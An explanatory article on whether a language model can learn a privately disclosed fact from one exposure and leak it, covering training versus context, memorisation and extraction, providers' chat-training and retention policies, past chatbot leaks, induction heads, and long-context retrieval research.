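# Can a language model learn a fact from a single exposure, and can that fact leak?

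## Two ways a language model can take in a fact

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A model can take in a fact from its context or from its training data. The context is the text the model reads while producing an answer, and it belongs to a single conversation. The training data is the text developers use to set the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine its predictions. Every user of the model shares the same weights.

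This difference largely determines what happens to something a person tells a chatbot in confidence. Suppose a chemist mentions an unpublished measurement of a new compound once, while asking a chatbot for help with a draft. Could the measurement later appear in an answer to a stranger? Many people have been asking questions like this since September 2026, when OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster asked whether the company had trained its model on unpublished drafts he had put into its tools. Smithsonian magazine reported his question in *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

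### Prediction, probability and the training step

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". A chatbot's software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again on the longer text. Chatbots answer questions the same way, because an answer is a probable continuation of a question.

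The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

P(text) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ given w₁) × … × P(wₙ given w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Products like this shrink very fast, so researchers usually take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. If a model gives each token of a twelve-token sentence a probability of 0.1, the sentence has a probability of 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion, and a natural log-probability of about −27.6. Text with a log-probability closer to zero is more probable.

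Training repeats one step a very large number of times. The training software runs the model over a stretch of real text, and at each position the model assigns its probabilities for the next token. The software compares these with the token that actually follows and computes the loss, which is minus the log-probability of that token. The loss is close to zero if the model gave the right token nearly all the probability, about 2.3 if it gave one chance in ten, and about 6.9 if it gave one in a thousand. Gradient descent, the standard algorithm, then works out for each weight which way a small change would reduce the loss, and moves the weight slightly in that direction:

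new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the average loss

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the nudge. Jurafsky and Martin explain that the loss in the formula is an average over all the tokens in a batch, the group of texts that the software processes together. Each sentence therefore shares its nudge with the rest of the batch. The loss on a text is minus its log-probability, so a step that lowers the loss raises the log-probability by the same amount.

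Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across enormous collections of text, mostly from the web, and the loss covers every token. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set, such as legal or medical documents. Instruction tuning, one form of fine-tuning, uses requests paired with good responses, and the loss covers only the response. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a reward function scores them (for example, by checking the answer to a math problem), and the update makes high-scoring responses more probable.

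### The fact in a context

Suppose the chemist types "Brelanite loses its magnetism at 212 kelvin" into a chat. The compound and the number are both invented. The sentence's tokens join the context, and every later prediction in that conversation can draw on them. If she asks for the temperature two lines later, "212" is already a highly probable next token. Jurafsky and Martin call this in-context learning. No training takes place, so the weights stay the same, and only the context and the intermediate values that the network computes from it change.

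A transformer, the type of network behind most current chatbots, keeps some of those intermediate values in a temporary store, the key–value cache. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) uses this store to put the two routes side by side. Simplified a little, if D is the text that holds the fact and Q is whatever the model has to predict afterwards, the routes are:

- through the context: the probability of Q given a memory computed from D, with the original weights;
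- through training: the probability of Q given an empty context, with weights that D has changed.

The memory lasts as long as the context does. When the conversation ends, Jurafsky and Martin write, "whatever was learned has vanished". A stranger's conversation starts from the same weights but a different context, so the model doesn't carry the 212 into it. However, the provider may still hold a stored copy of the chat, and a developer can later use that copy as training data, so a fact given in context could also enter the weights.

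### The fact in the training data

The sentence has a slower and much smaller effect on the model when it is in the training data. Jurafsky and Martin mention a model with 405 billion parameters (essentially its weights) and more than 15 trillion tokens of training text. A twelve-token sentence that occurs once would make up less than one part in a trillion of that text. The model trains on it in a single step, as one of many texts in a batch, and every later step adjusts the same weights to suit other texts. The same sentence would make up a far larger share of a fine-tuning set of a thousand sentences, which is one reason "the model trained on it once" can describe very different situations.

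If the effect survives, it affects everyone who uses the model. The weights contain no separate record of the sentence that an engineer could look up or delete, because training spreads each adjustment over the whole network. To find out whether the model has retained anything about brelanite, an investigator generally has to examine the model's outputs and the probabilities it assigns.

It also matters where in a conversation the fact appears. In instruction tuning as Jurafsky and Martin describe it, the chemist's message would be the request, and training would not directly push the model to reproduce it. If the chatbot repeated the 212 kelvin in its reply, that reply would be the response, and training would raise the probability of the number. Reinforcement learning is even less direct, because an update can reinforce the fact only if the model's own responses contain or use it.

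### Three meanings of "learned"

People who say that a model has learned a text may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Recognition is the least demanding. A model recognises a text if it gives that text a higher probability than comparable unseen texts. Suppose training raises the probability of each of the twelve tokens in the chemist's sentence from 0.1 to 0.15. This makes the sentence about 130 times as probable, and comparing it with similar sentences from outside the training data could well reveal the difference. But its probability is still only about one in eight billion, so a chatbot would almost never write it.

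Verbatim recall means producing a training text word for word, or nearly so, from its beginning or another cue. The cue makes this much easier because it leaves the model less to produce. If the first six tokens are supplied and the remaining six have a probability of 0.15 each, the chance of an exact completion is about one in 88,000. At 0.9 each, it is better than one in two. Verbatim recall needs a high probability at every token, whereas a modest rise spread over many tokens is enough for recognition.

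Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, tested recognition and recall separately on the models of the time. After a single exposure, most models recognised the studied sentences almost perfectly, but their recall was far from perfect. Orhan had chosen the training settings to maximise memory, and the finding has not carried over well to ordinary pretraining, where Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, found at most a faint trace of exposure for ordinary sentences.

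The gap between the two abilities can be very large. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) found that for some books a passage with a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ could still count as memorised, although nobody could run the model enough times to see the passage appear. They therefore distinguish memorisation from extraction, which means getting a model to output training text that it memorised. A failed extraction does not show that the text was absent from the training data.

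Success can also mislead, because a model may write a sentence that was not in its training data if the sentence is predictable or the prompt already contains it. Cooper and colleagues give the extreme case of a prompt that asks a model to repeat a supplied text. Capable models do this equally well whether or not the text was in their training data. A test therefore needs a matched control, a text similar to the tested one but known to be absent from the training data.

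Fact recall is stating or using the content of a training text in other words. For the chemist, this is the ability that matters, since a stranger has no use for her exact phrasing. A model can hold a fact and recall its training text almost perfectly, yet fail to produce the fact when the request changes. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a small model on invented capitals. It completed "The capital of X is" almost without error but scored 0.0% on the list entry "- Capital of X:". A second model, which had earlier practised other request forms on different facts, scored 97.7% on that entry after identical training on the new facts. Both models saw the facts many times, so the experiment provides little evidence about single exposures. The direction of a question can also matter. *On the generalization of language models from in-context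 learning and finetuning* (2025) cites models that fail on "Who is A's son?" after fine-tuning on "B's mother is A".

A model can also have fact recall without verbatim recall. It might answer "212 kelvin" to a plain question but never reproduce the chemist's sentence, so a search for her wording would find nothing. Most of that sentence is ordinary English that any model predicts fairly well. The secret is in two or three tokens, the name and the number, and the probability of the whole sentence can rise without the link between those tokens getting stronger.

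### What a leak through the weights requires

For the chemist's measurement to reach a stranger through the weights, five things have to happen:

1. The text enters the data of a training run.
2. Training on it leaves a trace in the weights.
3. The trace survives the rest of training and is still there in the model that people use.
4. Somebody gives the model a prompt that brings the fact out.
5. The person who receives the fact can recognise it as true.

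Each link depends on the ones before it, so the chance of a leak is the chance that the text enters training, times the chance that it then leaves a trace, and so on down the list. If every link had a one in ten chance, for illustration, the chance of a leak would be one in 100,000. If any link is impossible, the product is zero, so a conversation that a provider keeps out of all training cannot leak this way. Proof that a company trained on somebody's chats establishes that the text entered training, and a successful recognition test adds that a trace survived, but neither shows that a stranger could have got the fact out.

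Some people can find the right prompt much more easily than others. Someone who tests the model by giving it the first half of a sentence must already have that half. The chemist could do this, and so could a colleague with a copy of the draft. A competitor who has never heard of brelanite has no reason to type the name. The risk of a leak is greater when the secret answers a question that people in the field are already asking, because an ordinary request may then be enough to reveal it.

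To make use of a leaked fact, a reader must also recognise it as true. Language models also produce false statements in fluent prose, and Jurafsky and Martin point out that nothing in the basic training methods enforces truth. A stranger who reads that brelanite loses its magnetism at 212 kelvin cannot tell whether the measurement was leaked or made up without testing it in a laboratory. This difficulty protects some secrets far less. A stranger can test a password by trying it, and a mathematician can check a proof, or follow up a promising idea for one, without knowing where it came from.

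None of this applies to a leak that bypasses the weights. A fact disclosed only once can leak without the model learning it if an outsider obtains the stored conversation, or if software places the chemist's text in another user's context.

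## Tracing where a disclosed fact goes and how often it is seen

The first step in judging a risk is to list every place a copy of the fact may have reached. The chemist typed her sentence into one chat window, but the provider (the company that runs the chatbot) may soon store it in several places, each accessible to different people.

### Where the text can go

The text first enters the context, where it can leak if other people or outside software share the conversation.

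The provider also stores the conversation. Besides the history that a user sees, providers keep copies to investigate abuse. Even the key–value cache can outlast a reply. OpenAI tells developers who use its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model, that it may keep encrypted cache data for up to 24 hours. A legal order can force a provider to give stored chats to outsiders. *How to judge (and minimise) the risk of using sensitive information* (Bradshaw, 2026), a guide for journalists, reports that a court made OpenAI give millions of chats to news organisations in a copyright case. It also reports that OpenAI received 75 government requests for content in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in 62 of them.

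People may read the chat as well. OpenAI allows authorised staff and contractors to open chats to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. Google says in the questions and answers accompanying its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, last updated in August 2026, that reviewers assess a subset of chats and suggest better responses, which it then uses to improve its models. If a reviewer's suggestion contains the fact, the fact can enter training in the reviewer's words as well as the chemist's. Both companies ask users not to type anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

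Memory features and retrieval stores carry text from one conversation to another without changing the weights. A memory feature saves notes about a user and adds them to the context of that user's later chats. A retrieval store holds documents in small pieces, and when somebody asks a question, the software finds the pieces closest in meaning to the question and puts them in the context. Whether the fact leaks this way depends on who can query the store. In its business products, Google lets Gemini draw only on documents that the person asking has permission to open, so a folder shared too widely could expose the brelanite draft to a colleague who didn't know it existed.

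Agents can make further copies of the fact. An agent is a model that software runs in a loop to carry out a long task with tools such as a web browser or a file editor. It may repeat the fact in files it saves, notes it writes to itself and summaries of its earlier work. In Bloomberg Government's *Trade Secrets Risk Exiting a One-Way Door* (2026), two intellectual property specialists warn that agent systems can reuse information in later outputs or pass it to other systems without the user noticing. When an agent sends the fact to another company's tool, that company's retention rules apply to that copy.

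Finally, a developer may put the chat in a training set. This is the only way the fact can enter the model's weights, so the rules about what goes into training sets are the most important ones to read closely.

### What the providers do by default

The large consumer chatbots train on their users' chats unless the user prevents it. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) describes a study led by the policy researcher Jennifer King, which examined 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies used chats for training by default, and King warned that this could include uploaded files. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (February 2026), the law professor Theodore Christakis reached the same conclusion about ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Both studies rest on public documents, and Christakis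 also examined the settings that users see. They are good evidence of what the companies reserve the right to do, but not of which chats the companies select for training.

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (March 2026), the company may train on the content of personal accounts by default, and opting out covers only new conversations.

Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) records that Anthropic previously trained on chats only if users switched the setting on, but changed its rule in 2025 to train on them unless users switch it off. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that the company uses the entire conversation for training. This excludes the raw content of connected services such as Google Drive, but includes any passage that someone copies from a Drive document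 into the chat.

Google's Keep Activity setting controls training and also saves the user's chat history, by default for 18 months, so a user who turns it off to avoid training also loses the history. Google says Gemini's settings don't control whether the company turns chats into anonymised data to improve its services.

| Personal accounts | How a user stops training | What the provider may keep after the user deletes a chat | Temporary or incognito chats |
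|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Turns off a setting; the history stays | A copy for up to 30 days; longer if OpenAI has already de-identified the chat, or for security or legal reasons | No training; OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Turns off a setting | A copy for up to 30 days; up to two years if safety systems flagged the chat | No training |
| Google (Gemini) | Turns off Keep Activity; Gemini stops saving the history | Chats that human reviewers have read, for up to three years | No training; Google keeps them for 72 hours |

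Clicking a feedback button can undo these choices. According to Christakis, a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down in ChatGPT lets OpenAI train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out, and xAI has the same rule for Grok. After a click, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. If a user with Keep Activity off submits feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of that user's chats, including uploads and data from connected apps. A chemist who has opted out but clicks thumbs-up on a well-edited paragraph may therefore also give the company the measurement mentioned earlier in the conversation.

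Chats flagged for safety review are another exception, because Anthropic may use them to train models for its safeguards team whatever the user's setting. A model that only sorts messages into harmful and harmless doesn't write text that a stranger could read, so this use carries less risk of a leak than training a chatbot on the same messages.

The default is the reverse for business customers. OpenAI does not train on data from its business products or its API unless the customer opts in. Anthropic makes the same promise in the commercial version of *Is my data used for model training?*, with an exception for customers who send feedback. Google promises not to use business customers' content to train generative models outside their organisation without permission.

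Whether a disclosed fact is used for training depends on the product as much as the company, and can also depend on whether the user pays. In *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*, Google promises not to train on what Gemini reads inside those programs, but it trains on data from the separate Gemini app by default. Under its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, Google doesn't use paying developers' prompts to improve its products. For developers on the free quota, an older version, *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), allowed both product improvement and human review. An employee who is covered by a company contract but also has a free personal account can therefore put a document under different terms by pasting it into the personal account.

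A provider that promises not to train on a customer's data may still store it. OpenAI normally keeps API logs for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and it keeps files, retrieval stores and saved conversations until the customer deletes them. Some customers can get zero data retention, under which the provider stores no prompts or answers. Anthropic restricts this option for its most capable models, which are listed on its *Covered Models* page and included its newest models in November 2026. It keeps prompts and outputs from these models for at least 30 days, for businesses as well as individuals, though it offers eligible customers a temporary exemption.

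### What de-identification removes

Providers usually promise to de-identify chats before training on them, which means removing names and other details that point to the user. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says the company cuts the link between the chat and the user's ID, such as an email address, and uses software to filter or obscure sensitive data. OpenAI says only that it takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information in its training sets. In King's study, some of the six developers made no such statement.

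These steps might delete nothing from "Brelanite loses its magnetism at 212 kelvin". The sentence contains no name, address or account number, and a personal-data filter isn't designed to remove temperatures. De-identification hides who made the measurement, but the chemist wants to protect the measurement itself.

It may not hide her very well either. Christakis points out that names, unique facts and story details in a conversation can identify someone in context. If only one laboratory in the world makes brelanite, any chat about the material's magnetism points to that laboratory.

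Users can also lose control of a chat once it has been de-identified. OpenAI exempts chats from its 30-day deletion rule if it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account. Google disconnects chats from the account before sending them to outside reviewers, and it keeps reviewed chats after the user deletes the originals. Anthropic, by contrast, says in *How long do you store my data?* that it won't train future models on a chat the user has deleted.

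Cutting the link to the account can also make it harder to find out later whether the chemist's chat was in a training set. An engineer may be unable to look up the chat under the chemist's name, and would have to search the data for her words.

### How one disclosure becomes many exposures

People who say they told a chatbot something once usually mean they typed it once. The model can process that text many more times, and the times it appears in a context have to be counted separately from the times it appears in training data.

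In a chat, the software resends the earlier conversation to the model with every new message. If the chemist mentions 212 kelvin in her first message and the chat runs to 20 turns, the number is in the context for all 20 replies. The key–value cache avoids reprocessing the earlier text each time, but that text still influences every reply. Similarly, an agent that opens the same file ten times during a task reads the fact in it ten times. None of these readings changes the weights, but each is another chance for the fact to end up in a reply, a summary, a saved file or a message to an outside tool.

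The number of times a fact appears in training depends on how many copies the provider stores and how it turns them into training records. Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem, writes 30 drafts of the paper, pastes each into a new chat and discusses it for 20 turns. Each draft states the theorem once, so the model reads it 30 × 20 = 600 times in context. Suppose also that her settings allow training and that the developer uses all 30 chats. This is pessimistic, because Bradshaw thinks the chance that a company trains on any given conversation is tiny, though he gives no figure.

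The statement occurs 30 times in the training data if the developer makes one training record from each chat, and 600 times if the developer makes a separate record for each reply and includes all the earlier conversation in it.

Developers often deduplicate their data, which means removing repeated text. A filter that removes only exact copies would remove none of these records, because every draft differs a little from the last and every record within a chat is longer than the one before. A filter for near-duplicates can remove many of them. Suppose the mathematician thoroughly rewrote the paper twice, so that her drafts form three groups of ten similar versions, and the draft makes up most of the text in every record. A filter that keeps one record from each group would then leave three statements of the theorem.

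| How the developer builds the records | Before deduplication | After removing exact copies | After removing near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record per chat | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| One record per reply | 600 | 600 | 3 |

This table counts only the statements in the drafts, but the chatbot's replies can add more. If the chatbot restates the theorem in five of its 20 replies, each chat contains six statements. With one record per chat, that makes 180 statements before deduplication and 18 after the near-duplicate filter. If instruction tuning computes the loss only on the responses, training directly pushes the model to reproduce only the chatbot's restatements, of which there are 150 before the filter and 15 after it.

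The filter may also remove fewer records than in this example. If the drafts are short and the discussions long, the records have less text in common and the filter keeps more of them. Removing duplicates from her chats leaves a co-author's chats in place if the filter treats them as different documents. Developers may also train on the same data more than once, and two passes would double every number in the table.

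In a real case, the person who disclosed the fact can work out part of this count by exporting their chat history and checking how many chats and drafts contain the fact and how often the chatbot repeated it. Only the provider knows which chats it selected, how it built the records and what its filters removed. Christakis recommends that providers who train on chats publicly describe such measures and the remaining risk.

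### When a model could have learned it

A model cannot have learned in training anything that arrived after its last training data. Bradshaw gives the example of GPT-5.6, whose main training data ended in mid-February 2026 (its knowledge cutoff), about five months before he wrote. If the mathematician first typed her theorem into a chat in May, it wasn't in that main data.

However, a knowledge cutoff does not necessarily cover every stage of training. OpenAI says its models go through pretraining, further training and continued improvement once they are in use, and it may use different kinds of information at each stage. Bradshaw notes that chats chosen for training on human preferences can influence a model sooner than chats in the pretraining data. A company may also replace the checkpoint, the saved version of the weights, behind a product without changing the product's name. An investigator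 therefore needs the dates of the first disclosure and of the latest data, from any stage, used to train the exact checkpoint that gave the suspicious answer. If the disclosure came after that data, training cannot explain the answer. Web search, a memory feature or a retrieval store still could, because they add new text to an old model's context.

When a user turns training off, Anthropic stops using both earlier and later chats for future training, but the data stays in training runs already in progress and in finished models. If a user turns training on, the setting also covers old chats they later resume, so adding one line to a forgotten conversation can make it eligible for training.

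The risk can also last for years. Anthropic (2025) extended its retention period to five years for users who allow training. A chat from December 2026 could enter a training run as late as December 2031, unless the user deletes it or turns the setting off. Even if a test finds no trace of the theorem in today's model, a future model could still learn it.

### The leaks on record

Several chatbots have exposed private conversations, but in the best-known cases the text travelled through stored copies.

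In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's chats in their own history. OpenAI took the service offline and traced the fault to a bug in redis-py, open-source software that its servers used to fetch stored user data. The bug sometimes delivered one user's data to another. It may also have exposed the first message of some new conversations, and payment details of about 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. The leak did not involve the language model and would have happened even if OpenAI had never trained on users' chats.

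In 2025, ChatGPT conversations became searchable through a sharing feature. Users could create a public link to a conversation and tick a box that let search engines list it. According to Bradshaw, the investigator Henk van Ess found more than 100,000 of these conversations. OpenAI removed the option, but copies remained in an internet archive. Van Ess found another 90,000 shared chats from several chatbots in 2026, and Christakis mentions about 370,000 Grok transcripts that search engines had indexed. Many people who shared chats seem to have thought they were sending a link to one person.

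Scatter Lab launched the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda in December 2020 and withdrew it the next month, after users noticed names and addresses in its replies. The company had built it from private messages that people had submitted to its other apps, one of which analysed couples' conversations. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined the company in April 2021. The commission found that Scatter Lab had trained the model on billions of messages and had also stored about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties. Luda chose its replies from these stored sentences, so a private remark that occurred only once could reach a stranger word for word without the model having to reconstruct it from its weights.

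These cases are consistent with Bradshaw's claim that nobody has publicly documented a chatbot revealing one user's uploaded document to another user. He is writing about what a model can learn from uploads, and in that sense the claim holds up, since none of the three leaks required a model to learn anything. Lee Luda shows that the claim would be wrong if it were about private messages and chatbots in general. Christakis writes more cautiously that public cases of mainstream chatbots reproducing identifiable private chats "appear limited". When he asked five chatbots about the risk, DeepSeek gave an example of confidential project information reappearing in a separate session, but he warns that chatbots' statements about their own data practices are unreliable.

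The absence of documented cases is some evidence that chatbots do not often recite uploaded documents to strangers, because somebody would probably have recognised a distinctive page or name by now. It is weaker evidence about leaks of a single number or a reworded idea, which would be far harder to notice. The stranger who receives one may think the chatbot made it up, and the person who disclosed it never sees the stranger's chat.

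## What a model can do with a fact stated once in its context

A model can normally use a fact as soon as the fact has appeared once in its context. This ability depends on attention, the part of a transformer that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one.

### How attention finds and copies a fact

A transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, several attention heads move information between positions. A small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately. An attention head works in three steps:

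1. For every position, it computes a key, a value and a query. The key labels the information at that position, the value is the information itself, and the query encodes what kind of information would help predict the next token.
2. It multiplies the current position's query by the key of each position so far, which gives a score for how well they match. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one.
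3. It adds up the values in proportion to their shares, and adds the result to the current position's vector.

If the position of "212" gets a share of 0.9, nearly everything this head brings forward comes from that one token. In principle, it matters little whether the chemist typed the number ten tokens ago or ten thousand.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, described how two heads can work together to repeat something that has occurred only once. Suppose a contact list contains the made-up entry "Velsk 555 0147", and the name Velsk comes up again several pages later. If each of the three parts is one token, the copying works like this:

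1. When the model first processes the entry, a head in an early layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "555" now also carries the information that "Velsk" came just before.
2. At the second "Velsk", a head in a later layer computes a query that matches positions preceded by "Velsk". This is the induction head. It gives the position of "555" most of the share.
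3. The induction head copies "555" forward, which makes "555" more probable as the next token.
4. The software adds "555" to the context. The same process then finds "0147", the token that followed "555" in the entry.

The last step can go wrong if the list also contains "Morrin 555 0192", because "555" now has two possible successors. A head can avoid this error by matching several recent tokens instead of one, since only one entry contains "Velsk 555". Olsson and colleagues allow for this by defining an induction head as one that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current or recent tokens last time and makes that token more probable.

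The experiments used random tokens because no model could have memorised such a sequence in training. The weights contain a general copying procedure that works for any name and number, and the context supplies the particular number, so a model can repeat a phone number that did not exist when its training ended.

Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers and switched off individual attention heads more than 50,000 times. In small models, switching off the induction heads made in-context learning much weaker. Their evidence for large models was mostly correlational. Induction heads form during a short period early in training, when in-context learning also improves sharply.

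*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the more direct test on larger models. The researchers switched off the induction heads in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. On made-up token sequences, the two smaller models fell to chance, while the largest did far worse than before but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. The largest model's result may mean that other components share the work as models grow, and today's leading models are much larger than any of these three.

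Induction heads form during training. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied this process in a simplified two-layer transformer. They found that only three directions of change in the weights accounted for how an induction head formed, and that the time it took to form grew with the square of the context length.

### How one worked example changes behaviour

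The same mechanism may help explain few-shot learning, in which a model continues the pattern of a few worked examples in its prompt. With a single example, this is called one-shot learning.

Suppose the chemist wants to turn her notes into database entries. If she only asks for "an entry", the model might write a sentence, a table row or a paragraph. She could instead show it that the note "tormite loses its magnetism at 88 kelvin" becomes "TORMITE / Tc / 88 K", and then give it the note about brelanite. The most probable continuation is then "BRELANITE / Tc / 212 K". The model can pick up the capital letters, order, abbreviation and unit from one example, without her explaining them.

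Literal copying cannot produce this entry, because "BRELANITE" and "212 K" do not appear in the example. Olsson and colleagues suggested that some heads follow a looser version of the same rule. If something similar to A was followed by something similar to B, the heads make B more probable after A. Heads identified by their literal copying also seemed to contribute to more abstract tasks, though Olsson and colleagues considered their evidence for large models circumstantial.

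A worked example affects later answers as strongly as an instruction does, and people often use real records as examples. A clinic that wants a chatbot to sort patients' messages may put ten real ones in the prompt to show it how. Those messages are then in the context of every conversation that uses the prompt.

### Why some researchers describe context as a weight update

Some papers describe in-context learning as an "implicit weight update". The phrase refers to a mathematical equivalence, but a reader worried about leaks could easily misread it as saying that chatting with a model changes it.

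Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, considered a single transformer layer. Call the output of its attention step a when the fact is absent from the context, and a + δ when it is present. The MLP then multiplies this output by its first table of weights, W. They asked what change to W would give the same result without the fact, and found that the smallest such change is

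ΔW = (W × δ) × aᵀ / |a|²

where aᵀ is a written as a row and |a| is its length. With single numbers in place of vectors, suppose W is 3, a is 2, and the fact raises the attention output to 5. The normal calculation gives 3 × 5 = 15. The formula gives a change of (3 × 3) × 2 / 4 = 4.5, and the altered weight gives the same result without the fact, since 7.5 × 2 = 15.

*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to the more complicated layers of current models and tested it on Google's Gemma 3. One prompt asked for a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. When the researchers removed the prompt and changed the weights according to their formulas, the model gave almost exactly the same probabilities as the original model had given with the prompt.

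However, they had to calculate a new patch for every token of the forecast. Each calculation also began by running the original model on the full context, so they still needed the text that the patch replaced. An ordinary chatbot calculates no such patch, and its weights stay the same. Dherin and colleagues write that the equivalent computation is "never performed on the hardware".

They also show that the implicit token-by-token changes have the form of gradient descent, the algorithm used in training. They note that this follows partly from algebra, because any series of additions to the weights can be written that way. They found an exact match with a real training step only for a simplified kind of attention with specially chosen weights.

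Dherin and colleagues also tried to approximate the changing patches with a single fixed "thought patch" that could stand in for a long prompt. If a developer saved such a patch and applied it to a model, the implicit update would become a real change to the weights. Anyone assessing a leak should treat the saved patch as another copy of the prompt.

### The same facts in context and in fine-tuning

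*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested whether a model can answer the same questions after reading a text as after training on it. They used invented facts, and fine-tuned one copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, on each set. They gave an unmodified copy the same facts in its context, cutting the largest sets to an eighth of their size. They scored answers by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the right statement and to wrong ones.

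The largest difference came from 3,600 short texts about fictional celebrities. For one group of celebrities, the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington" followed by "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In the test, the model had to pick the name that matched a description from four options. With the texts in context, it was right nearly every time. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right, though guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. The texts also covered a second group of celebrities, whose names sometimes came after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model consistently chose names it had seen after a description.

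A second set contained 100 comparisons between nonsense creatures, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated in ten training examples. The model then had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". It again did better with the comparisons in its context than after training on them, but the gap was smaller. The nonsense words may be part of the reason, because the model's in-context score on the celebrities also fell considerably when the researchers replaced the names with nonsense.

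The researchers tested simple deductions with 69 small syllogisms. For example, the model had to infer from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp, choosing from six possible statements. It did somewhat better than chance after fine-tuning, and much better when the information was in its context.

The gap between context and fine-tuning was smaller on a richer set of 2,200 short articles about 110 invented categories of animals and objects. After fine-tuning, the model got some reversals right, probably because other facts in the articles pointed to the same answers. Having the articles in context helped very little when they gave only a new category's parent category and the model had to infer the rest. On some questions, including syllogisms, a smaller version of Gemini did worse with the articles in context than after fine-tuning.

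In a preliminary experiment, Lampinen and colleagues invented a procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. They either put worked examples in a model's context or fine-tuned the model on the same number of examples, and they varied that number. With few examples, putting them in the context generally worked better, and adding more to the context barely changed the score. Fine-tuning took more examples to match that score, even though the model trained on each one several times.

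Researchers could close much of the gap between fine-tuning and in-context learning by having a model read the facts in context and write out rephrasings and consequences, then fine-tuning on that text along with the original facts. This often worked better than giving the model the facts in context alone. A developer who generates extra training text from users' chats could therefore make a fact in those chats more usable to the model than training on the original wording alone would.

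Anyone who can question the model while the chemist's sentence is in its context can probably get more than the sentence itself. They can ask which compound loses its magnetism at 212 kelvin, which reverses her statement. They can also ask whether brelanite is magnetic at room temperature (about 293 kelvin) and get a correct "no". A filter that blocks replies containing "212" would miss that answer.

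### Finding one fact in a long context

Current models can take in a million tokens of context, roughly the length of several novels. The standard test of whether they can still use a single fact is needle-in-a-haystack, in which researchers plant one sentence in a long text and ask the model about it. By mid-2025, leading models scored almost perfectly on simple versions. *NeedleChain* (2025) argues that such tests can overstate how well a model understands a context, because finding one snippet is easier than keeping track of everything in the text.

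The test also becomes much harder if the question shares no words with the fact. In *NoLiMa*, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) wrote questions with as little overlap as possible. For example, the text might mention that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question would be which character has been to Helsinki. At 32,000 tokens, 11 models scored less than half their scores on short texts. The researchers suggest that attention has more trouble finding the right position in a long text without matching words to guide it.

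Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) reports that 72.4% of these questions also require outside knowledge, such as the city where the museum stands. Chroma, which makes retrieval software, therefore separated the two difficulties. It tested 18 models with fixed pairs of facts and questions and changed only the amount of surrounding text. All the models became less reliable as the text grew, and they declined faster when the question was less similar to the fact. The position of the fact in the text made no notable difference.

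Statements that resemble the fact also lower models' scores. In one of Chroma's tests, the fact was a college classmate's best writing tip, which was to write every week. The researchers added sentences that were similar but did not answer the question, such as one giving a college professor's best tip. One such sentence lowered scores, and four lowered them further. Claude models often answered that they could not find the information, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. *UNREAL* (2026) reports that passages a search had selected as relevant to the question hurt performance more than the same number of random passages, even when the right passage was present.

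*Hidden in the Haystack: Smaller Needles are More Difficult for LLMs to Find* (2025) reports that short facts are harder for models to find than long ones. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that extra text can lower a model's performance even when the model retrieves the right passage.

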